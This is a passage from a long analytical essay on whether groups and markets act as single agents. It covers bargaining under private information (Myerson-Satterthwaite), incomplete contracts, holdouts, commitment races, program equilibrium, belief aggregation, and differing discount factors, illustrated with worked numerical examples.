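Pettit had already rejected several versions of this view in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). According to Moen, Pettit relies on Daniel Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if we can successfully interpret it as one. List and Pettit also compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain. We can understand someone's behaviour from her beliefs and goals without knowing what each neuron is doing, and those beliefs and goals can stay the same while the neurons' activity varies. Moen replies that neurons, unlike judges, don't act strategically.

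Pettit's argument about explanation is the stronger one. Showing how the judges produced a verdict doesn't prove that the court didn't reach one, just as a full account of someone's neurons wouldn't prove that she had no beliefs. Moen's point about prediction is harder to answer. If members often misreport their views, a group's past judgments are a poor guide to its next one. The frequency of misreporting must vary a great deal between groups, and is probably lower in a court that publishes its reasons and follows precedent than in a committee that votes in secret.

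Rovane (2014) objects that List and Pettit still treat human individuals as agents by nature. In her view, rational unity always comes from effort and will, in a single human life as much as in a group.

This raises the question of who makes the effort when a group first becomes an agent. Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) points out that, for Pettit, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, which seems to be something only an existing agent could do. Perhaps the members adopt the procedure as individuals, each for their own reasons, just as John and David could sign their pizza contract before they had a complete ranking as a pair.

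## Whether competent participants can always strike the bargain

John and David would both gain from their pizza contract, but they may still fail to agree on it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people will reach an efficient outcome through bargaining if it is free and everyone knows who holds which rights.

Suppose Alice's cattle trample Bob's mushrooms. Keeping one more cow would earn her $30 and cost him $50. If the law makes her pay for the damage, she won't keep the cow. If it doesn't, Bob can pay her $40 to give it up. Alice gives up the cow in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

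Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. People have to find each other, draft the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Skill reduces these costs, and experienced negotiators also foresee more of what could go wrong. But other obstacles arise because people are good at pursuing their own interests. They hide what they know, hold out for a larger share and make threats, and more skill may not remove any of these obstacles.

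### When each side has a secret

Suppose Alice owns a jar of peppers that Bob might buy. The jar is worth between $0 and $1 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Half the time, Bob values the jar more than Alice does, and in those cases the difference averages a third of a dollar. If they traded in all of those cases, the average gain across all cases, including those without a trade, would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of a dollar, or about 16.7 cents.

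Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. They proved that no method of bargaining can ensure the two trade whenever the buyer values the item more, if both are free to walk away and no outsider contributes money. If the valuations are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one dollar, making all of those trades would produce an average gain of 1/6 of a dollar, or 16.7 cents. The most the two can achieve on average is 9/64 of a dollar, or 14.1 cents, about 84% of the full gain.

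To see why, suppose the jar is worth 61 cents to Bob instead of 60. He could still behave exactly as he would if it were worth 60. He would get the jar just as often and on the same terms, and it would be worth a cent more to him each time. His expected gain must therefore be higher by at least one cent times his chance of getting the jar when it is worth 60 cents to him.

If the jar always goes to the person who values it more, Bob's chance of getting it when his value is b is b. His expected gain rises with b at a rate equal to that chance, so it is at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible values. By the same reasoning, Alice must also gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay them the other 1/6.

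Alice and Bob can reduce what they need by giving up the least valuable sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in this example, Bob's value must exceed Alice's by an average of at least half a dollar over the sales that go ahead. If Alice and Bob skip every sale where the difference is less than g, the average difference is g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches one half when g = 1/4. They then trade in 9/32 of all cases, for an average gain of 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64 over all cases.

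A simple game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this. Alice and Bob each write down a price, and if Bob's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone, Alice writes two-thirds of her value plus 25 cents, and Bob writes two-thirds of his plus 8.3 cents. If the jar is worth 40 cents to her and 60 to him, she asks for 51.7 cents and he offers 48.3, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of 20 cents.

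Making the traders smarter would not help, because the theorem already assumes that both are perfectly rational. If Bob always wrote his true value, Alice could expect to make 9 cents by writing hers, but 12 cents by asking for 60. Shrewdness keeps the traders from achieving the full gain in this game, which they would achieve if both were honest.

More elaborate bargaining doesn't help either. Whatever strategies Alice and Bob would use, they could instead tell their values to a mediator who plays those strategies for them. If Alice could gain by lying to the mediator, she could also have gained by changing her strategy in the original bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to consider methods in which both people tell the truth, and their result covers every other method too.

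The losses are often modest. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) studies an even simpler method, in which a third party sets a price and the two people trade only if both are willing. Neither person gains by lying, because nothing they say affects the price.

| Rule | Chance of a sale | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
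| Trade whenever Bob's value is higher (impossible) | 50% | 16.7 cents | 100% |
| Trade when it is higher by at least 25 cents | 28% | 14.1 cents | 84% |
| Trade at a fixed price of 50 cents if both agree | 25% | 12.5 cents | 75% |

Kang and Vondrák proved that when both people's values come from the same distribution, a price equal to that distribution's average always achieves at least half of the full gain. The losses vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so secrets about value are a more serious obstacle for two business partners than for the thousands of people who trade a large company's shares.

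### Ways around the theorem

The theorem's assumptions do not always hold. Suppose the jar is worth either $1 or $4 to Alice and either nothing or $3 to Bob. At a fixed price of $2, every worthwhile sale takes place. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this is no longer true if there is even a small chance of any value in between.

The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that efficient trade may also be possible when people can choose how much to trade. The theorem also assumes that each person always gets the same value from an extra dollar. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is usually possible if people's utilities don't depend too strongly on their private information.

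A more general solution is to agree before anyone learns their value. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found a method that is efficient and needs no subsidy. In the pepper example, one version gives the jar to whoever reports the higher value and makes Bob pay Alice this many dollars, whether or not he gets it:

1/4 + (b² − a²)/2

Here a and b are the values that Alice and Bob report. Both do best by telling the truth, and before they know their values, each expects to gain 1/12 of a dollar. But if Bob learns that the jar is worth less than about 41 cents to him, he expects to lose money and would like to withdraw. They must therefore sign a binding contract before they learn their values.

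John and David sign their pizza contract before they know which offers will come, but they already know their own tastes. If David's tastes were secret, he could exaggerate how much giving up his veto would hurt him. The contract argument works best when people sign before they have found out what they want.

The other solution is for participants to prove how much they value what is being traded. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* raised Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as an objection to the contract argument, then considered whether smart contracts (agreements that a computer carries out automatically) could reveal private information only under agreed conditions. The commenter thought they would probably be too expensive to be worthwhile in every case. Smart contracts would also need evidence to check, and it's much harder to prove how much you like anchovies than to prove your bank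 balance.

### Why contracts leave things out

Even people with no important secrets often leave gaps in their contracts. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, point out that contracts often don't say what happens if someone breaks them, and that employers rarely tie wages to industry conditions. Few contracts in 2020 had a pandemic clause, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart knew of no evidence of a rush to add them since.

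The cost of writing these clauses doesn't seem to explain why people leave them out, since a breach of contract is neither rare nor hard to describe. Private information may be part of the reason. If Bob suggests a low penalty for breaking the contract, Alice may suspect that he plans to break it. But private information usually gives people a reason to weaken a clause, not to leave it out. For instance, insurers who can't tell which customers are risky may offer limited cover, but they still offer some.

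Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart propose that a clause about one event can cause arguments about others. Suppose Bob supplies Alice's restaurant and occasionally has to make a special delivery. They consider a clause saying he will make one for $13 whenever it snows. In light snow, a delivery is worth $10 to Alice and costs Bob $6. In heavy snow, it is worth $20 to her and costs him $16. A court could verify that it snowed, but not how heavily.

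One day Alice needs a delivery for a reason the contract doesn't cover. The delivery is worth $50 to her and would cost Bob $40. If they have no snow clause and both think an equal split of the $10 gain is fair, they agree on $45.

The clause gives them more to argue about. Bob can say that he makes $7 on a delivery in light snow and that this delivery creates $6 more value, so he should get half of the extra on top of his $7, for a profit of $10 and a price of $50. Alice can say that he loses $3 in heavy snow, so adding the same $3 brings his profit to zero and the price to $40. If they settle on $45, each feels cheated of $5 and may do the job grudgingly. If each reduces the other's benefit by 50 cents for every dollar they feel cheated of, they waste half of the $10 gain.

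In this model, people who broadly agree about fairness may do better to leave the clause out, while people who disagree strongly should include it, because they would argue anyway. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart therefore expect contracts to become less detailed as a relationship lasts and people come to share an idea of fairness.

This is a plausible account of people but a weaker objection to Soares, because his competent participants would have no obvious reason to choose the most self-serving comparison and then do a worse job out of resentment. It explains, however, why skilled lawyers don't bring real markets much closer to his ideal. Sharing each gain as it arises also doesn't fix everyone's weights in advance, so a group that relies on renegotiation can be path-dependent even if it wastes nothing on any single occasion.

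### Holdouts and threats

Agreement becomes harder when many people must consent. Suppose a developer could earn $1.2 million from a site made up of ten plots, each worth $100,000 to its owner. There is $200,000 to share, but if every owner insists on a profit of $25,000, the project fails.

If everyone knows what the plots are worth to their owners, the developer can offer each owner $110,000 on condition that they all accept. If each owner's valuation is private, each has a reason to exaggerate it. In a larger group, one owner's exaggeration is less likely to stop the project, so exaggerating is less risky. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must consent, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is clearly worthwhile.

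Adding participants therefore makes agreement easier in a market, where a buyer can go to another seller, and harder in a committee with vetoes, where every member must consent. Many groups avoid holdouts by letting a majority decide, but majority rule can produce the cycles that Condorcet discovered.

The power to make binding commitments makes contracts possible, but it also allows threats that can prevent them. If Alice commits to accepting no less than $7 of a $10 gain, and Bob commits to accepting no less than $6, they both get nothing. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem. Whoever commits first can force the other to give way, so both have a reason to commit before they know what the other has done, and very capable agents might do so faster.

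Yudkowsky suggested a partial remedy in 2013. Suppose Bob thinks $5 each is fair, but Alice offers him only $4. If he accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, she expects slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by underpaying him. This protects him from exploitation, but if Alice sincerely believes her offer is fair, they will lose the whole $10 about one time in six.

### Two castaways and one place in the boat

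Another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that the contract works only if people can reverse their choices and have several opportunities to trade. John and David can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, but nobody can reverse a death. Suppose they are dying on a desert island, and a boat may arrive that can take only one of them. Neither would agree to let the other board, so the commenter expected bargaining to fail and one of them to kill the other.

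One reply was that the castaways don't have the strongly incomplete preferences that the contract argument is about. As a pair, they don't rank John's rescue against David's, but they prefer either rescue to both of them dying. We can treat the two rescues as a tie and give the pair a utility function.

The commenter had also described a case with the right pattern, where a useful contract would have required bringing someone back to life. Wentworth accepted that his argument may fail if some trades can never happen. A weaker version survives, because the group could still add a preference about an impossible trade without losing anything. But it would also gain nothing, so it would have no pressure to complete its preferences. Someone else suggested making the trade earlier, while the death is only planned for the next day.

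Irreversibility doesn't stop the castaways from finding a bargain. Suppose they are equally likely to win a fight, but one time in five a fight would kill them both. Each would have a 40% chance of surviving a fight and a 50% chance of surviving a coin toss, so they should both prefer the coin. But the loser of the toss will die unless he fights, and they have no way to enforce the agreement.

### Agreement without enforcement

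People who expect to deal with each other again can enforce agreements themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob can each do a favour every day that costs 1 point and gives the other 1.5. If both do, each gains half a point a day. If Alice stops, she gains 1.5 points that day, but Bob never does her another favour. If d is the chance that they will meet again after each day, she does better to continue when:

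0.5/(1 − d) ≥ 1.5

This is true when d is at least two-thirds. But repeated dealing only makes cooperation possible and doesn't guarantee it. Alice and Bob could also settle into never doing favours, since neither gains by starting alone.

A formal contract can even weaken this kind of trust. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart mention earlier research showing that people are more tempted to break an informal agreement if a formal one gives them a comfortable fallback. If Alice and Bob would still get 0.2 points a day after falling out, thanks to a written contract, d would have to be at least 77%.

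In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how agents could cooperate even if they meet only once. Each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other's text. Alice and Bob could both submit a program that does the favour if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise refuses. If Alice changed hers to save 1 point, she would lose Bob's favour, which is worth 1.5. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved that players can reach any feasible outcome this way, as long as it gives each of them at least what they could guarantee themselves against hostile opponents.

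These programs are fragile because one extra space in the text would end the cooperation. Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more robust version in 2014, in which each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem ensures that two such programs cooperate even if their texts differ. Caspar Oesterheld suggested in 2019 that a program could simulate the other and copy what it does. The program sometimes cooperates without simulating, which prevents an endless chain of simulations. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended this to larger groups in 2024, but proved that simulation alone can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

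Programs of this kind might also help when agents have private information. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton showed in 2022 that, under certain conditions, agents can reach efficient outcomes if they can verifiably disclose what they know and make the disclosure depend on how the others will use it. Alice could reveal her value on the condition that the other party's program would not exploit it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply here because she can prove her value instead of just reporting it.

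In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares instead relies on the agents reasoning by logical decision theory, under which Bob gives up a dollar so that Alice can gain a million, because she would have done the same for him. Soares and Yudkowsky developed a version of this theory, functional decision theory, in 2017.

In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that following the theory can mean accepting a guaranteed loss for the sake of possibilities one already knows did not happen. Bob's dollar is a mild example, since he knows that the million has gone to Alice. It may have been useful for him to be someone who would pay, but it doesn't follow that paying is rational now. MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm, so it is unclear whose choices are linked.

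The first objection matters less here, because an agent that could bind itself in advance would have a reason to do so whichever theory is correct. The second is more damaging, because Bob gains nothing from his willingness to pay if Alice wouldn't have paid in his place, or if her decision had nothing to do with reasoning like his. Soares's argument is most convincing for near-copies and for agents that can inspect each other, and much less convincing for ordinary traders.

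Agents that can trust each other completely still have to choose between efficient agreements. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied programs that can renegotiate when their demands conflict. In 2024 they proved that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can be sure of at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The three also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this. Suppose one restaurant gives Alice 10 points and Bob 4, another gives her 4 and him 10, and they get nothing if they don't agree. Renegotiation then guarantees each of them 4. But if they are dividing $10, one efficient outcome gives Alice nothing, so she is guaranteed nothing.

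### Why nobody has grown rich from the missing contracts

Wentworth and Lorell challenged economists to explain why, if real markets have no representative agent, nobody has grown rich by arranging the missing contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they say that a third party could arrange them for a share of the gains, and that most of the work would be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits were obvious to ordinary people.

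One reason competent participants might not strike a bargain is that they may have nothing to gain from it, as in the earlier market where Alice eats mostly mushrooms and Bob mostly peppers. Even when there is a gain, it can be smaller than the cost of a contract, as it might be when Alice and Bob insure each other against the outsider's first deal.

A third party doesn't know the traders' private values either. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that an intermediary can't arrange fully efficient voluntary trade without subsidizing it. An intermediary who wants to make money makes trade even less efficient. If Alice and Bob can trade the jar of peppers only through a broker, her most profitable policy is to allow a sale only when Bob's value is at least 50 cents higher than Alice's. On average, she makes 4.2 cents and Alice and Bob share another 4.2 cents, so half of the possible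 16.7-cent gain is lost. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) studies the problem more generally and finds that trade through a self-interested broker achieves some guaranteed fraction of the full gain under certain conditions but not others.

People grow rich by arranging contracts through insurance companies, futures exchanges and investment banks. Part of the answer to Wentworth and Lorell is that the easiest opportunities have already been taken. But competitors can usually copy a new contract, so its inventor may not keep much of the profit.

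Someone may also know which contract is missing but fail to get many people to trade it. The economist Robert Shiller argued for years that people should be able to insure themselves against falling house prices, and he helped create futures contracts on American house prices, which began trading in Chicago in 2006. Very few people traded them. Since a gain can exist without anyone being able to collect it, the absence of people who got rich by arranging missing contracts is weak evidence that markets already act as one agent.

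## Members who differ in beliefs or patience

Suppose Alice and Bob can strike any bargain they like. By the earlier argument about joint plans, an efficient plan maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. This gives the pair a single utility function if they agree on the probability of everything. If they disagree about probabilities, they can still make an efficient plan, but the pair behaves in a way that an ordinary utility maximizer would not. Differences in patience cause a similar problem.

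### Averaging beliefs and tastes

An expected utility maximizer has one set of probabilities and one utility function. The obvious way to turn a group into such an agent is to combine the members' probabilities and, separately, their utilities, then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to show what can go wrong. Each values winning at 1, losing (which is fatal) at −5, and not fighting at 0. Suppose each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight.

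If we average their utilities, a duel is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so the averaged agent would refuse a duel that both men want. If the group's probability that a given man wins lies between the two men's own estimates, the group prefers the duel only when it counts one man's utilities more than 41 times as much as the other's and is at least 83% sure that the more heavily weighted man will win.

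Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that the problem is general. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any beliefs all its members share and that its choices are always Pareto-efficient. The only rules that meet these conditions take the group's probabilities from a single member.

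Hylland and Zeckhauser looked for a rule that would work for any group. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a single group with fixed beliefs and tastes, and still found that the group must copy one member if it maximizes expected utility and prefers whatever all its members prefer. If the group must also prefer an option that some members like better while the rest are indifferent, copying one member also fails, because that member may be one of the indifferent ones.

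These results assume, roughly, that no member's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of the others'. A working version, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), also makes exceptions for groups whose members all have the same utilities or all have the same probabilities.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The gentlemen agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) called this spurious unanimity. If spurious unanimity gives a group no reason to act, the group can ignore it and the impossibility disappears.

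Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require the group to follow its members only on options for which they agree on the probability of every outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They proved that the group meets this requirement exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs.

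Surprisingly, this condition determines the group's beliefs as well as its tastes. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 50% chance of rain. One ticket gives a pizza if it rains and a salad if it doesn't, and another gives the reverse. Whatever Alice and Bob think of pizza and salad, both are indifferent between the tickets, so the group must be too. If the group prefers one food to the other, it must also think the chance of rain is 50%. The rest of the proof extends this reasoning to events whose probabilities the members dispute.

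Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement to duel is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) applies the same idea to trade. If Alice swaps mushrooms for peppers because she likes peppers more, neither side is making a mistake, since tastes can't be wrong. But if people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be wrong. The paper therefore counts a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some shared belief under which everyone still would. The duel fails this test because the gentlemen can't both have more than an 83% chance of winning.

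Even agreement about probabilities can mislead a group. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem called complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because they have different private information. The asset in the earlier example was equally likely to be worth $1, $2 or $6. If Alice knows that it isn't worth $1, and Bob knows that it isn't worth $6, both think there is a 50% chance that it is worth $2. The condition requires the group to use 50% as well, although Alice and Bob could work out by combining what they know that the asset is certainly worth $2.

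A group can also leave disputed facts open. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups that hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It builds on 2016 work by Danan and colleagues, who required a group to respect unanimity when its members have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. They showed that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and that every probability the group considers must be a weighted average of ones its members consider. If Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%, the group could consider every probability from 20% to 80%. If it accepted only the bets that look good at all of those probabilities, it would leave many bets unranked, as the joint fund described earlier did.

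Even if a group ought to ignore spurious unanimity, we should expect competent participants to bet. If Alice and Bob both want to bet, a group that refuses leaves both of them worse off by their own estimates. This gives them the same kind of reason to sign a contract as John and David had to give up their vetoes.

### Plans that settle bets

In 2017, Critch worked out what an efficient plan looks like when the people making it disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

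If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities after seeing the cake can't carry out this plan, because it would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two-thirds and Bob the whole cake only if her weight were at most one-third.

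We can find the right weights by starting from the moment before anyone sees the cake, when the best plan maximizes the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Each person's expected utility uses that person's own probabilities. Alice's is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green, and Bob's has these probabilities reversed. Suppose both weights, w₁ and w₂, are 0.5. The part of the sum that concerns red cakes is:

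0.5 × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (Bob's utility)

The robot's choice for a red cake doesn't affect the part of the score that concerns green cakes, so the robot can maximize each part separately. For a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.05. Giving the whole cake to Alice scores 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5.

The same reasoning works for any series of observations. At each point, the robot should choose the action that maximizes:

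w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o]

Here o is everything the robot has observed, and P₁(o) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the robot has done. E₁[u₁ | o] is the utility Alice would expect from the action if she updated her beliefs on the same observations. Bob's terms are defined in the same way. If Alice and Bob start with the same beliefs, P₁(o) always equals P₂(o), so their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

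Multiplying the weights by these probabilities is like settling a bet. Wealth moved between the traders in the earlier prediction market by the same rule. If the robot divides a series of cakes, and neither Alice nor Bob changes their beliefs from one cake to the next, Alice has 81 times Bob's weight after two red cakes in a row.

This system differs from a standard expected utility maximizer in two ways. First, it never combines Alice's and Bob's beliefs into one set of probabilities, because it uses each person's beliefs only to judge what is good for that person. It therefore avoids Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, which assumes that the group's values don't depend on anyone's beliefs. Second, evidence changes its priorities. A standard maximizer that learned the colour of the cake would revise its beliefs, but if nobody cared about the colour, it would keep dividing cakes as before.

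The plan also depends on Alice and Bob sticking to it. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing, and he would like to go back to equal halves. Critch and Russell note that many contracts between people who disagree will contain hidden bets of this kind, and that the loser must remain willing to honour them. They wanted to make shared control of powerful AI systems attractive enough that countries would not race to build their own.

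They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption for competent people. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities can't still disagree once their current opinions are common knowledge. Alice should therefore ask why Bob is so sure that the cake is green before she bets against him. If they can't both have good reasons, the bet is another case of spurious unanimity. At any shared probability of red, at least one of them would expect no more than 15 from the bet, while half a cake is worth 20.

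### Members who discount the future differently

People usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each period of delay reduces a reward's value to her by 10%, and Bob has a discount factor of 0.5. They share every reward and choose the option with the highest average value to the two of them.

| | Alice | Bob | Average |
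|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 next period | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period 5 | 5.90 | 0.31 | 3.11 |
| 13 in period 6 | 6.91 | 0.20 | 3.56 |

The pair prefers 10 now to 13 next period, but it prefers 13 in period 6 to 10 in period 5. When period 5 arrives, the choice will be between 10 now and 13 next period, so the pair will switch to the 10. Neither member switches, since Alice always prefers the 13 and Bob always prefers the 10. The pair's preference reverses because Bob hardly cares about anything five periods away, which leaves Alice to decide almost alone when the options are that distant.

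An outsider can use this as a money pump. Suppose the pair is due to receive 10 in period 5. It will swap this for 12.5 in period 6, which has an average value of 3.42. When period 5 arrives, 12.5 next period is worth only 8.75, so the pair will swap it for 9.5 immediately. The two trades leave the pair with 9.5 in period 5 instead of 10.

Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people with different discount factors share what they consume, every Pareto-efficient method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates. This is true whether or not the method weights people equally.

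*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), an earlier draft of the same article, also shows that a weighted sum always makes the group present-biased, meaning less patient about the near future than about the distant future. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward t periods away has an average value of 1/(1 + t) times its immediate value. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to describe impulsive individuals. A researcher who fitted one agent to the population's average choices could therefore conclude that people are impulsive when none of them is.

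Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. We might expect the voter with the middle discount factor to decide everything, but Jackson and Yariv show that cycles are common. Suppose Carol, whose discount factor is 0.1, joins Alice and Bob, and they vote on three series of shared rewards:

| Rewards now, next period and the period after | Carol (0.1) | Bob (0.5) | Alice (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 10, 20, 20 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 44.2 |
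| Y: 13, 15, 20 | 14.7 | 25.5 | 42.7 |
| Z: 15, 3, 32 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 43.6 |

Carol and Bob prefer Y to X, Carol and Alice prefer Z to Y, and Bob and Alice prefer X to Z. Bob is the middle voter and likes Y best, but Z beats Y because it offers more now, which attracts Carol, and more at the end, which attracts Alice.

### Giving more weight to the patient

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's conclusion runs together three properties that a group's preferences might have:

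- Time consistency: the group never wants to abandon a plan that it made earlier.
- Time invariance: the group ranks future rewards in the same way whenever it is asked, as long as the delays are the same.
- Stationarity: on any given day, delaying two options by the same amount doesn't change which of them the group prefers.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Alice and Bob as a pair can't have stationary preferences, because their combined patience depends on how far ahead they look. So they can't have both time consistency and time invariance, and Jackson and Yariv assumed they keep time invariance.

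If they give it up, they can avoid the reversal by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period. After five periods, Alice's weight is proportional to 0.9⁵ and Bob's to 0.5⁵, so she has about 95% of the total. Waiting for 13 is then worth 13 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 11.4, so the pair keeps to its plan and refuses the outsider's second trade.

This may seem unfair to Bob, but Millner and Heal give an example in which keeping the weights equal seems worse. The twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ada spends most of her share in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who ignored the past and still gave them equal weight at 70 would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada until both had the same amount again. Most people would say that Ada has already had her share.

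When people can consume separately, changing their weights can benefit everyone. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a group that divides its income efficiently in every period. Impatient members take more of it early on, which leaves more for patient members later. The group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted by how well each member tolerates changes in consumption.

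For example, suppose Alice's discount rate is 5% a year and Bob's is 20%. If both have logarithmic utility, their tolerance is proportional to what they consume, so the group's rate is weighted by their shares of income. If the group's income stays constant and they start with equal shares:

| | Bob's share | The group's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 10 years | 18% | 7.7% |
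| After 20 years | 5% | 5.7% |

A group can become more patient over time even if none of its members does. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that this happens whenever the members discount at different constant rates and tolerate larger changes in consumption as they consume more. The group still has a representative agent who maximizes a sum of utilities over time, but this agent doesn't discount at a constant rate. The agent's patience can also depend on how rich the group is, even if no member's patience does.

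Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everyone commits to the plan at the start. If Alice and Bob each own half of the wealth, they need no further agreement, because Bob, who is less patient, can spend or borrow early and live on less later. If they share what they consume, such as a house or a park, Bob has to accept having less and less say over it, and by year ten he would want to renegotiate.

### One agent or several

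One can read changing weights as evidence that there is no single agent. Someone who watched the robot with red cakes would conclude that it favoured Alice, and would be surprised when it gave Bob a green one. Alice's and Bob's needs have not changed, so it is odd to say that one agent wanted Alice to have the cake and then wanted Bob to have it.

On the other reading, the agent is whatever follows the plan, and its plan never changes. Critch and Russell prove that, apart from cases where someone has no weight, a plan is Pareto-efficient for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best plan for a certain imaginary agent. This agent starts out unsure whether it lives in the world as Alice sees it, where only her utility matters, or in the world as Bob sees it, where only his does. Its initial probabilities for the two worlds are the original weights, and it updates them by Bayes' rule.

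Similarly, Millner and Heal find that when members differ in patience, multiplying their weights by their discount factors leads to the same choices as keeping the weights fixed and measuring everyone's lifetime utility from the day of the agreement.

We can write down a utility function for the robot if we include the cake's colour in the outcome. The robot acts as if red and green were equally likely, and as if giving Alice the whole cake were worth 27 when it is red and 3 when it is green. Including the colour gives a complete ranking because Alice and Bob have agreed on how to respond to everything the robot might see, whereas in the earlier market without contracts, some outcomes remained unranked even after we added more detail.

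The second reading better answers whether the group wastes anything. A group that follows such a plan never reverses it, so an outsider can't exploit its changing priorities. Judged by its members' original beliefs, the group also leaves no shared gain unclaimed. But a utility function over whole histories is much less useful for prediction than one over cakes or pizzas. We can calculate what the group will do next from its members' starting weights, probabilities and discount factors, but not from last year's choices alone.

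This also limits what Wentworth and Lorell's contract can achieve. If John and David disagree about which offers will come, an efficient contract may shift weight from one man to the other depending on which offers arrive. Under the contract they agreed to, the pair's ranking of toppings would then depend on its history again.

The group also behaves like a single agent only as long as it keeps to its original plan. Millner and Heal describe a country that discovers a large oil deposit. Each generation decides how much to extract, and it weighs the opinions of its patient and impatient citizens afresh instead of using weights inherited from the people who found the oil. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this case better than time consistency does, so one generation may plan to leave oil in the ground and the next may extract it.

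## Tests in households, villages and laboratory groups

Couples are a good test of whether bargaining leads people to act as one agent. A couple has only two members, who usually know each other's tastes well and can bargain every day for years. If couples don't act as one agent, a stock market is unlikely to do so.

### One utility function or two

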